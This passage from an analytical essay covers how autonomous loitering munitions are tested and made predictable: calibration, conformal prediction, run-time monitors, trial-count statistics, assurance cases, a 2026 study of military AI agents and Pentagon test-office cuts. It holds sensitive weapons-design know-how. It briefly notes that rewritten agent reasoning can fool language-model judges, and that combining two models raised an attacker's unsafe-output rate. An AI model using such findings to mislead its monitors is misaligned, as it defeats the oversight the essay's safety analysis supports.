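Engineers would like the munition to detect unfamiliar conditions and break off. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review methods for this, called out-of-distribution detection, as part of the safety case for autonomous systems. A neural network converts each picture into a long list of numbers before it calculates a score. In a common method, engineers store the lists for the training pictures and measure how far a new picture's list is from the nearest stored lists. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the munition treats the picture as unfamiliar. Engineers might set the threshold so that the munition wrongly rejects 5% of familiar pictures.

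The detector works if the pictures that cause mistakes also differ greatly from the training pictures. A careful decoy doesn't, because its makers want it to look like a tank. Neither does a real tank whose crew has just surrendered, since most of the picture is familiar. The detector can also cause problems when it works. If it flags every snowy scene, the munition can't be used in snow, and the brigade will be tempted to raise the threshold for flagging.

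Calibration addresses the program's overconfidence in the Air Force trial. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that, for example, about 90% of the objects it scores at 0.9 are labeled correctly. Engineers compare the scores with the results on pictures kept out of training, then rescale the scores to match. Correct rescaling would have lowered the Air Force program's scores for views from above to around 0.25, too low for any sensible threshold. But if engineers had calibrated it only on oblique views, they would have had no reason to lower those scores.

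A change in the base rate can make confidence scores miscalibrated even if every tank and tractor looks exactly as it did in the test. Suppose half the objects in the test were tanks, and nine out of ten objects scored at 0.9 were tanks. In the brigade's box, only 1 object in 100 is a lawful target. The odds that an object with that score was a tank were 9 to 1 when tanks and other objects were equally common. With 99 other objects for every tank, the odds fall to 9 to 99, so an object with the same score is a tank about 8% of the time. A commander who knows roughly how common the targets are can correct for this.

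Conformal prediction can guarantee a minimum rate at which the labels a classifier returns include the correct one. Engineers set aside, for example, 99 labelled pictures and calculate how badly the classifier's output for each one fits the correct label. They sort these misfit values and note the 90th smallest. For a new picture, the software keeps every label whose misfit is no larger than that value, so it may return "armoured vehicle", or "armoured vehicle or tractor". If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, the misfit of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the software keeps the correct label at least 90% of the time. With *n* pictures and a permitted error rate of *α*, engineers use the value at place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. They could then allow the munition to attack only if "armoured vehicle" is the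 sole label left.

The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies even to a system that nobody fully understands. It does require new data to resemble old data, and an enemy's actions or a snowfall can make them differ. Even when the data do not shift, the guarantee is only an average across all pictures. If 900 of 1,000 pictures show open ground and 100 show snow, the software could be right on 882 of the first group and 18 of the second, which is 90% overall but only 18% in snow. Engineers can require separate guarantees for snow or for civilian vehicles if they have enough labelled pictures of each.

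A run-time monitor is a simple program that overrides the weapon's more complex software when the weapon is about to break a stated limit. It does not improve the classifier, and engineers check it separately. They can prove, for example, that it orders a turn at the right distance from the edge of the box. Suppose a munition flying at 100 km/h needs four seconds to turn away, covering about 110 metres, and jamming has made its position uncertain by 300 metres. The monitor must then order the turn about 410 metres before the edge. That leaves about 84% of a 10 km by 10 km box to search, but only about 35% of a 2 km by 2 km box.

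Monitors make the worst case foreseeable as long as the limit depends on something they can measure, such as position, time or height. A rule like "do not attack ambulances" doesn't meet this condition, because the monitor would need its own classifier and would no longer be simple. A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on, and there may not be one for an armed munition over a town. Spazian and colleagues warn that extra layers of protection can add complexity or lead operators to rely too heavily on the machine.

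The oldest safeguard is to use the weapon only in a narrow range of conditions. The Red Cross paper notes that limits on the task, the environment, the time and the area make the consequences more predictable. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives such limits as one reason why the Goalkeeper and Phalanx guns, which defend against incoming projectiles, have caused far less concern than newer weapons. These guns stay in one position, so their surroundings vary less.

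Manson describes a similar idea for a war in the Pacific. The military would give civilian ships time to leave a section of sea and then treat everything still there as hostile, so the software would only need to detect that something was present. Civilians' safety would then depend almost entirely on the warning rather than on the software's ability to classify ships. The plan does not account for a lifeboat, or for a trawler that misses the warning because its radio is broken. Manson notes that the military would also have to keep its own vessels out of danger.

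An envelope protects people only from changes in the conditions its designers thought to list. A designer may list altitude, light and weather but never consider tanks without turrets. The munition's users also have to notice when they have left the envelope and accept that they must stop using the weapon in the middle of a battle, even though it still appears to work.

Most of these safeguards, when they work, make the system predictably hold fire where it would otherwise have launched an attack no one foresaw, which is better for civilians.

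### How to test for predictability

A test of predictability should measure both the munition's performance and how well people can foresee its behaviour. There is little official guidance on this. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, an announcement of Holland Michel's 2020 study, says governments have not made clear how anyone could measure or enforce an appropriate level of predictability.

Evaluators should first hold out whole conditions for testing, not random frames. Drone video consists of thousands of nearly identical frames. If engineers divide them at random, the classifier will have trained on a frame taken a fraction of a second before each test frame, and the test will overstate its accuracy. A more realistic test is to train without any snow and test on snow, then do the same for forests and other conditions. The average fall in accuracy gives a rough idea of how much accuracy might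 fall in the next unknown condition.

That idea is only as good as the variety of conditions in the collection, so a red team, a group whose job is to make the system fail, should choose the final ones. The team should include people who have camouflaged real vehicles, and it should keep its choices secret until the engineers have frozen the software. Each condition can be used this way only once, because it becomes part of the familiar data after the engineers have seen the result and adjusted the classifier.

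Before each flight, evaluators tell the operators what the conditions will be and ask them to forecast what the munition will do. The operators, who should again be ordinary soldiers, can write down the probability that the munition will pick the right vehicle and the probability that it will attack something protected.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The figures below are invented.

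| Condition | Forecast that it picks the right vehicle | Runs in which it did | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 95% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Thick fog | 5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Fresh snow | 80% | 30% | 0.46 |
| View from directly above | 90% | 20% | 0.65 |

The munition is useless in fog, but the operators know this, so their predictions score almost perfectly. It performs better in snow but is much more dangerous there, because the operators expect it to work. In the last two rows, the operators score worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Better training, a clearer manual or a rule against flying in snow might fix that without any change to the software.

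If the munition succeeds at random in half its runs, no forecaster can reliably score below 0.25, however well they know the weapon. That score is fair, because nobody could predict what the munition would do on its next flight. Evaluators should also compare the operators' forecasts with a crude one, such as that the munition will always perform as it did on a clear day. If the operators' forecasts are no more accurate than the crude one, their training has taught them nothing about the munition's limits.

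A red team can test only the conditions it thinks of, so a good score in those conditions does not prove that the next unfamiliar one will go well. But the test does show whether the people who launch the weapon roughly know where it fails, which accuracy figures do not show.

### Soldiers are unpredictable too

Armies have always sent soldiers into conditions that no training could prepare them for, and some have panicked or shot at their own side. A defender of autonomous weapons can fairly ask why a machine must be more predictable than a frightened young soldier. Kraus reports that a key member of the Maven team, who witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot" and that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

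He may be right about that shot, but his own project's record contradicts the general claim. Soldiers identified tanks more accurately than Maven did, and the gap was wider in snow. But even if machines are not better everywhere, the objection holds as long as the uncertainty about them is no worse than the uncertainty armies already accept.

Errors combine differently among soldiers than among munitions that share software. If 100 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging a certain situation, on average one of them will get it wrong, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. If 100 munitions run identical software, and there is a 1% chance that the software misjudges the situation, the average is also one error per 100. But there is a 99% chance that none of them makes the error and a 1% chance that all of them attack the wrong thing. Corvinák's *Lethal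 autonomy* (2025) makes this argument about mass-produced weapons in general, and concludes that the risk of a single weapon is the wrong thing to assess.

Soldiers' errors are not fully independent, because soldiers share training, rumours and bad orders. Patriot crews in 2003, for example, had all learned to trust the same misclassifications. Munitions with identical software won't always make the same errors either, since each one detects its target from a different angle. Engineers who find a fault in that software can also correct every copy faster than an army can retrain 100 soldiers. This helps if a brigade launches 100 munitions one at a time over several weeks, but not if it launches them all in the same hour.

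People also have a lifetime's practice in predicting other people. A sergeant can see that a soldier is exhausted or angry and keep him away from a checkpoint. UNIDIR quotes Holland Michel's view that all complex weapons fail, but the ways autonomous ones fail are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong for failures caused by snow, viewing angle or damaged tanks, which armies now know to test for, but it fairly describes the failures that remain after testing. A commander's best protection against those is to launch fewer copies of the weapon at once.

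## How much testing can show before a weapon is used

Trials of adherence to targeting restrictions, human control and predictability all produce counts, such as wrong attacks per opportunity or faults that operators missed. People who judge a weapon by its adherence tend to believe that enough trials can justify using it, but people who put predictability first reply that no number of trials covers the conditions nobody thought to try. The statistics mostly support the second view, although they support the first for modest error rates in familiar conditions.

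### Three thousand trials without a wrong attack

If the brigade's munition has the same probability *p* of making a wrong attack at every opportunity, and the outcome at one opportunity doesn't affect any other, the chance of no wrong attacks in *n* opportunities is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A munition with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong attack at each opportunity has about a 90% chance of making none in 100 opportunities, so a clean record that short does little to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

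To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, evaluators need enough trials that a munition with rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. They set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small rates this is roughly 3/*p*. If the munition makes one wrong attack during the trials, evaluators need more trials for the same confidence, because they have to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none. The last column of the table assumes an army that launches 50 munitions a day, each with 20 opportunities to attack something prohibited.

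| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no wrong attack | Trials needed with one wrong attack | Wrong attacks per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 0.1 |

Three thousand perfect trials are therefore compatible with almost one wrong attack every day. The 95% means that a munition that makes wrong attacks at a rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that a munition that passed is good, which also depends on how many bad designs are tested.

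Munitions that meet the requirement often fail this test. One with a true rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37% chance of making no wrong attacks in 3,000 trials. To have a 90% chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 28,000. Evaluators can be more lenient by planning 4,700 trials and allowing one wrong attack, but they have to choose this plan before they start. If they plan 3,000 trials, see one wrong attack and then add 1,700 more, the chance of passing a munition with a rate of 1 in 1,000 rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

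At 20 opportunities per flight, 3,000 opportunities take 150 flights, which a serious weapons programme can afford. Evidence about human control is harder to gather. The operator trial described earlier produced 30 faults for each combination of jamming and workload. Even if the operators stopped all 30 wrong attacks, evaluators could rule out only miss rates above 9.5%. Showing that operators miss fewer than 1 in 100 would take 300 faults for each of the four combinations. If one simulated attack in 20 contains a fault, that means running 24,000 simulated attacks.

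### The classic limit for life-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing software such as aircraft controls would require. Engineers wanted such software to have a probability of failure between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion on flights of one to ten hours. At a rate of 1 in a billion on a ten-hour flight, the software would fail on average about once every 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure would take over a million years with one test copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

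Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault found and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

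The other way is to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 inputs and fail independently, they fail together once in 100 million. But confirming that figure directly would take about 300 million trials, and programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so their versions may fail on the same inputs. The same problem applies to a munition that attacks only when its camera and its radar agree. Requiring agreement very probably helps, but multiplying the two error rates is valid only if the errors are independent.

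Testing weapons can still be useful, because this limit concerns failure rates below 1 in 10 million per hour, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 opportunities is far easier to demonstrate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Trials cannot support a manufacturer's claim that a weapon will almost never make a mistake, however often an army uses it.

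### How war breaks the assumptions

The formula is valid only if trials are independent, their conditions resemble those of the war, and the weapon does not change. Trials on a test range can easily fail to be independent. If the munition flies over the same 30 lorries 100 times, evaluators can count 3,000 trials. But if the classifier gives each lorry nearly the same score every time, they have learned little more than they would from 30 trials, which rule out only rates above 9.5%. Failures may also be correlated in war, because a whole batch of munitions may meet the same new decoy at about the same time.

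The test conditions matter even more. Suppose 1% of the 3,000 trials took place in snow. Even if those 30 trials produced no errors, they would again rule out only error rates above 9.5% in snow, and most of the evidence would come from the wrong conditions for a winter war. Running 3,000 trials for each of the 4,320 combinations of weather, light, terrain and so on counted earlier would take about 13 million trials.

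Evaluators can reduce this number with combinatorial testing, in which they choose combinations so that every *pair* of conditions occurs at least once. A few dozen would be enough. The method works well if most faults come from one or two conditions acting together, but it may miss a fault that requires snow, dusk and a steep camera angle at once. Even a perfectly random sample of last year's battlefield conditions may predict performance poorly once the enemy has discovered a weakness in the weapon.

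Butler and Finelli add that a system whose failure rate changes over time needs even more testing than one with a constant rate, because evaluators have to estimate the rate again for each period. A weapon's failure rate can change whenever engineers update its software.

### What simulation adds

A computer can simulate thousands of flights of the munition overnight, including in blizzards and over crowds, conditions that no range could safely provide. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says a simulator made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible because it allowed realistic scenarios with dense enemy threats.

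Simulated flights, however, rely on a model of the world that evaluators first have to check. The classifier should give a simulated tank about the same score as a real tank in the same light, and the simulated radio, flight path and behaviour of people on the ground also need checking. The simulated enemy is the hardest part to validate because there is nothing to compare it with until the war begins. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December, governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires validation of the simulations that testers use to supplement live data, with particular emphasis on how faithfully they represent the system and its environment.

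The trial-count formula applies to the simulator too. Suppose evaluators repeat 300 simulated opportunities on a real range and see no wrong attacks that the simulator missed. They can be 95% confident only that the simulator misses wrong attacks in fewer than 1 in 100 opportunities. Another million clean simulated runs would not improve that figure unless the evaluators had independent reasons to trust the simulator.

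Simulation is therefore better for finding faults than for proving there are none. If a simulated munition attacks an ambulance, evaluators can recreate the scene on a test range and see whether the real munition does the same.

### When test evidence expires

Retraining a neural network can change all the numbers that store what it has learned, and engineers can't tell by reading the new numbers whether the classifier has become worse at something else. Strictly speaking, the 3,000 clean trials apply only to the old version. Similarly, if engineers repair the software after a wrong attack during the trials, the trials up to that point apply only to the unrepaired version. The figure of 4,700 trials with one failure assumes that they didn't change the software after the failure.

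At ten flights a day on a test range, with 20 opportunities per flight, 3,000 opportunities take 15 days. A brigade that retrains its munitions every week would therefore never launch a version that had completed its trials.

Evaluators can recover some of the lost evidence by replaying recorded flights through the new version. This takes hours instead of weeks and is a good way to detect problems introduced by the change. But a replay that finds no problems covers only the recorded scenes. The Department of Defense requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that they do not share with developers and that includes examples unlike the training data. Evaluators must also consider how compressing a model to fit a smaller computer affects it.

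Test results can become outdated even if the software hasn't changed, for example when the enemy adopts a new kind of camouflage. The manual requires programme managers to define in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding, and testers to make it possible to detect changes in the data promptly. These rules are sensible, but a commander who learns of a change doesn't know from that alone how dangerous the munition has become. Until new results arrive, the cautious course is to use the munition only in the conditions and with the software version that evaluators tested.

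### Assurance cases

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for the claim, and an argument that links the two. For the munition, the claim might be that it makes fewer than 1 wrong attack in 1,000 opportunities against vehicles in open country, by day and without snow. The evidence would be 3,000 trials without a wrong attack. The argument would have to explain why the test vehicles resemble the ones in the box, why the trials were close to independent, and why the munitions in storage run the same software as the ones tested.

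Writing out the argument makes it easier to challenge. A reviewer who accepts all 3,000 results may still ask why every test vehicle was on a road. A commander can also see from the narrow claim when it no longer applies, which isn't possible with a general statement that the munition is "97% accurate".

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) warn in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from safety engineering and weakened their meaning. A document called a safety case may contain claims that nobody could verify or that have nothing to do with an accepted level of risk. The remedy is to check, for each claim, whether any possible test result would have led the document's writers to reject it.

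### The August 2026 study of AI agents

Testing becomes much harder when the system is an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses which tools to use and which information to look up. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether existing methods could fulfil such promises.

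Researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 distinct testing practices. They examined what each practice assumes about the system being tested, and interviewed a dozen specialists in testing, procurement and policy. They identified eight assumptions, all of which are less likely to hold for AI agents.

| What testers assume | How agents weaken it |
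|---|---|
| Evaluators can sort possible behaviour into classes and test samples | Agents devise new courses of action as they work |
| Evaluators can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose their own sources |
| The system connects to a fixed set of tools and databases | Agents can gain tools and helpers after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of stable behaviour | Each step influences the next, so small differences grow |
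| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Agents' stored memories alter their behaviour without one |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text and pass on each other's errors |
| An operator can supervise the system | Agents are opaque and fast, and delegate work to other agents |

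One of the study's scenarios shows how the first assumption fails. An agent that allocates forces proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A conventional test plan would classify both moves as unit reassignments and might test only the harmless one. In another scenario, three agents plan supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is valid by itself, but they assume different positions and timetables, so the fault appears only when somebody combines them.

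According to Richard and colleagues, the problem lies in the argument that links evidence to claims. A programme can complete every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. Combining parts is a particular concern. In an experiment they cite, an attacker got unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time from either of two models alone, but 43% of the time by using them together. The attacker combined the models deliberately, so the figures do not predict how often a military staff's own AI agents would go wrong.

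One proposal is to replace the general claim that a system is safe with ten narrower claims. Three concern what the agent may do: that evaluators trust it only for a stated role and context, that they can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks acceptable, and that software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent carries them out. Another three concern change over time: that evaluators can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, that they can trace the change to its cause, and that their corrections reach every place where the agent has stored the faulty information, soon enough to matter.

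The remaining four claims apply to groups of agents. Evaluators should test the assembled group, not just its members, monitor the messages between agents, trace failures to their origin, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group.

No published evidence yet establishes these claims for any military system. Richard and colleagues think evaluators could support the claims about the bounded role, the recognition of bad plans, the enforced rules and a measured range of variation once the methods mature. To measure variation, for example, evaluators give an agent the same planning task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record every step. They can later compare the agent in service with that baseline, or with a frozen copy of the version they approved.

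Using a language model to judge long records of an agent's work has a serious weakness. Research that the study cites found that rewriting the agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, can raise the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. The study therefore recommends using such judges for exploration and sorting rather than certification. Where evaluators cannot produce evidence, it recommends that approval expire under stated conditions and that a named authority take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty.

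The study relies on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Its conclusions about how agents affect test methods are based on reasoning rather than trials, and many of the proposed remedies have appeared only in preprints. It also leaves human supervision to later research, although oversight is half of what the Pentagon promised.

The study excludes ordinary image classifiers. The brigade's munition has no memory between missions and cannot add tools to itself, so most of the eight assumptions hold better for it than for a planning agent. The main problem it shares with such an agent is with inputs, because the enemy controls what its camera sees. An army may therefore have good evidence about its munitions and very little about the software that recommends where to send them.

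### How safe is safe enough

Even with perfect statistics, a government would have to decide which error rate to accept. Under the trial-count formula, showing a rate of zero would take an infinite number of trials, and no army holds its soldiers or its artillery to that standard. Zero tolerance is attractive because every wrong attack may kill somebody whom the law protects, but it makes sense only for rules that engineers can prove the software follows, such as the rule that the munition must not begin a dive if its measured position is outside the box.

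Evaluators can test whether a weapon meets an agreed rate of wrong attacks. Whoever sets the rate has to say what they are counting, because 1 wrong attack per 1,000 opportunities to attack might mean that 1 in 10 actual attacks is wrong where lawful targets are rare. They also have to consider how many munitions the army will launch.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that engineers should measure the risk but democratic institutions should decide how much is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. They complain that AI developers are now setting the limits themselves and citing an arms race to justify it. The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect for weapons because the people at risk from a nuclear plant can usually vote on its safety rules, while the civilians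 in the munition's box had no say.

A third possibility is to require the weapon to do better than human forces. If soldiers would wrongly attack 1 in 200 of the protected people and objects they encounter, a munition that attacks 1 in 1,000 saves lives. People who compare autonomous weapons with frightened or exhausted soldiers naturally favor this standard, and it fits the legal duty to choose the less harmful means.

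The human error rate is poorly measured. Armies record attacks and investigate some of them, but nobody records every time a soldier saw a civilian and held fire, so there is no reliable count of opportunities for error. Investigators may never reach the site of an attack, and they may disagree about whether the dead were civilians. As with the Patriot shoot-downs, mistakes can be a large share of attacks but a tiny share of opportunities.

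Evaluators could get a better comparison by testing soldiers and the munition's software on the same recorded scenes. If the true error rates were 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000, they would need to test each on well over 2,000 scenes to have a good chance of confirming the difference. But soldiers watching a screen are not afraid of being shot, so they might perform better in the test than they would in battle.

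Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason not to rely on averages, since a weapon could make fewer errors than soldiers overall and still attack nearly everyone who surrenders in a certain posture. But when soldiers would otherwise carry out the attack, it would be odd to ignore how many civilians they would kill. A reasonable standard would set a maximum violation rate for each important restriction and also require the weapon to do no worse than soldiers in the same conditions.

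### Test rules and the shrinking test office

The Pentagon's 2024 manual covers all three senses of "safe". Testers must evaluate how often the system performs unintended tasks, how well users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and how well they can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. The manual sets no acceptable error rate and no minimum number of trials. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover the language-model agents the department is now introducing.

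Britain's counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers governance, development and assurance throughout an AI system's life, and applies to AI across defence, not only in weapons.

Less than six months after the American manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E, the office that had written it. DOT&E oversees the armed services' tests and reports on them to Congress. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office would shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Hegseth said the office's redundant and non-essential functions slowed the delivery of weapons, and Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025)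 reported his estimate that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied in a June statement that they would lead to service members' deaths (Office of Senator Warren, 2025).

The testing office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The testing office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, for several reasons. GAO concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing of the programmes that remained.

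These cuts leave every test in place, but they reduce the number of people outside a weapons programme who can notice that its trials were too few or too easy. An assurance case depends heavily on such people. Their expertise is hard to replace quickly, because a reviewer of autonomous weapons needs to understand both statistics and combat.

On 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the revision of Directive 3000.09 that the White House had just ordered. He asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision compressed testing, but did not claim that this had already happened (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that adversaries might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that a host country would close its bases to American forces.

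On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to field defences against drones faster. According to ExecutiveGov, reviewers should finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers are to issue interim or time-limited approvals when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

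Much of this is reasonable. Two services gain nothing by repeating the same check on the same jammer, the ten days begin only when the reviewers have the information they need, and the memo also covers sensors and other equipment that doesn't attack anyone. For weapons that rely on machine learning, a great deal depends on what counts as a "material change". If retraining a classifier does not count, an old safety review could cover software that nobody has tested.

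### The case for fielding sooner

The officials behind the memo make a serious argument that delay is dangerous. While reviewers deliberate, drones continue to attack soldiers who have nothing to shoot them down with. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesman for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force who describes the policy as "treating administrative delay as risk". The officials quoted in the article don't estimate how many people have died because of delays, but the number could be large.

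Suppose a new defensive gun would save two soldiers a month, so delaying it three months for more testing would lead to six deaths. The gun may also have a fault that would kill one person a month for two years before anyone corrected it, so finding the fault in testing would save 24 people. On average, the extra testing saves more lives than the delay loses if it has more than a one-in-four chance of finding such a fault. That chance may be much lower for a gun with a long record and a minor software change, and higher for a new classifier used in a town. This calculation counts all deaths equally, but in this example delay kills the army's own soldiers, while a fault may kill civilians. An army that counts only its own soldiers' deaths will field weapons too early.

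Using a weapon in combat also produces data that test ranges cannot. An army that launches 50 munitions a day, with 20 opportunities each, accumulates 3,000 opportunities in three days, in real weather and against a real enemy. But a munition destroys its own camera when it attacks, jamming may stop it from sending its pictures, and often nobody can reach the wreck to see what it hit. As a result, the recorded mistakes are mostly those reported by survivors.

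Armies can get much of this information without letting untested software attack anyone. They can install the munition's software on unarmed reconnaissance drones, let it mark what it would have attacked, and have analysts check the marks. The results would show how well the classifier works in the current season and against the enemy's latest camouflage, but not how the enemy would react once the munition started to attack. A commander could then use the munition first where the evidence is strongest, against vehicles in open country by day, and extend its use as results come in. Interim approvals like those in Hegseth's memo would suit this approach well if each one specified the software version and conditions it covered, and lapsed when either changed.

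## When the three requirements conflict

With enough tests, an army could learn how often its munition breaks a targeting restriction, how often operators manage to stop it, and how well they predict its behaviour. The army would still have to decide what to do when a design change improves one of these results and worsens another.

### Weapons that meet some requirements and fail others

A weapon can have any two of the three properties without the third. The answers below are simplified, because real weapons have each property only to a degree.

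| Weapon | Attacks only permitted targets | People can stop it | People can foresee its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | No | No | Yes |
| Remotely piloted drone with wrong intelligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Radar-seeking missile without a radio link | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supervised swarm that plans its own attacks | Yes | Yes | No |

A mine is predictable, but it reacts the same way to a soldier and a child, and nobody can recall it. A piloted drone is under human control, since the pilot steers it and can break off the attack until the last few seconds. But it still destroys the wrong house if the intelligence report misidentifies the target.

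The missile in the table homes in on one type of military radar, and its crew fires it only where there is no housing nearby. The crew can't intervene after launch. The swarm is hypothetical. Its drones recognise their targets well, stay inside the permitted area and stop on command, but even their designers can't predict how they will divide up the targets.

A manufacturer that has demonstrated two of the properties therefore still has to demonstrate the third. An army could in principle buy a weapon with all three, but the requirements can conflict because one component often affects several properties. The brigade's loitering munition has one radio link, one score threshold and one classifier, and its designers can't set any of them separately for each sense of "safe".

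### Breaking off when the link fails

If the designers make the munition break off its attack whenever it loses the link to its operators, human control improves the most, because no attack goes ahead unless somebody could have stopped it. Adherence to targeting restrictions probably improves a little too, since operators catch some of the classifier's mistakes. The effect on predictability is mixed, because the crew knows what the munition will do under jamming but not how often the enemy will jam it.

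An enemy with a good jammer can completely defeat munitions that break off their attack when they lose their link, and civilians may also be worse off. Suppose the brigade has to deal with ten tanks, and the enemy jams eight of the ten flights. A munition attack harms 0.02 civilians on average with a working link and 0.05 without one, while an artillery barrage against the same tank harms 0.2. If the munitions carry on without a link, the expected harm is 2 × 0.02 + 8 × 0.05, or 0.44 civilians. If they break off and the brigade shells four of the remaining eight tanks, the expected harm is 2 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.2, or 0.84 civilians.

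With these invented figures, breaking off protects civilians only if the brigade shells fewer than two of those eight tanks. It may be right to leave the others alone, but a brigade under fire from the tanks is unlikely to do so.

### A higher confidence threshold

The table gives figures for the trade-off between wrong attacks and missed targets at three thresholds. It uses the earlier example of 1,000 objects, 10 of them lawful targets, with invented detection rates.

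| Threshold | Targets detected | False-positive rate | Targets missed | Wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 95% | 1% | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.97 | 70% | 0.1% | 3 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 40% | 0.05% | 6 | 0.5 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.97 avoids about nine wrong identifications and misses 2.5 more tanks, so the brigade avoids between three and four wrong identifications for every extra tank it misses. Raising it from 0.97 to 0.99 misses another three tanks and avoids only half a wrong identification. The first change is easy to defend, but the second is much harder because each missed tank can go on shooting at the brigade's soldiers.

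How much a miss matters depends on the weapon. If a loitering munition misses a parked tank, the brigade may get another chance the next day, but soldiers may die within seconds if a gun defending a base misses an incoming drone. An army could therefore reasonably set a higher threshold for the munition than for the gun, provided that few civilian aircraft fly near the base.

A higher threshold also gives the operator more time. The software presents about 19 possible targets at 0.90 and only 8 at 0.97, so the operator has more than twice as long to look at each picture. The higher threshold improves predictability less. If unfamiliar conditions lower the scores, the munition will hold fire, as the crew would probably expect, but the threshold won't stop errors that receive high scores, like those in the Air Force trial.

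### Freedom to adapt to new conditions

A munition that can adjust its classifier to what it sees may perform much better in unfamiliar conditions. For example, the version that evaluators tested might find 30% of tanks in snow, while one that adapts during the flight might find 70%. But the crew would then be attacking with a classifier that differs from the one they launched and that nobody has tested.

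Learning after deployment can improve or worsen adherence to the targeting restrictions. In one common method, self-training, the software uses its own most confident identifications as new training examples. If it has confidently labelled a snow-covered tractor as a tank, it trains on that mistake and becomes more confident that the next such tractor is a tank. Nobody on board can correct it. A remote operator with a working link could, but operators know how the old version behaved, so they may look for the wrong mistakes.

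Designers can recover some predictability by keeping the tested classifier on board and allowing an attack only if both it and the adapted version identify a target. The munition then spares every object that the tested version would have spared. However, if the tested version finds only 30% of tanks in snow, the pair can't find more than that, so most of the benefit of adapting is lost. The protection applies to each object, not to the whole flight. A munition that rejects the first tank keeps flying and may later come across an ambulance that both versions mistake for a target.

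A less ambitious solution is to let the munition adapt its route, height and search pattern but never its target profile. It could fly lower in fog, for example. The crew would find it harder to predict where the munition will be, but would still know what kind of object it attacks.

### Letting an operator override a restriction

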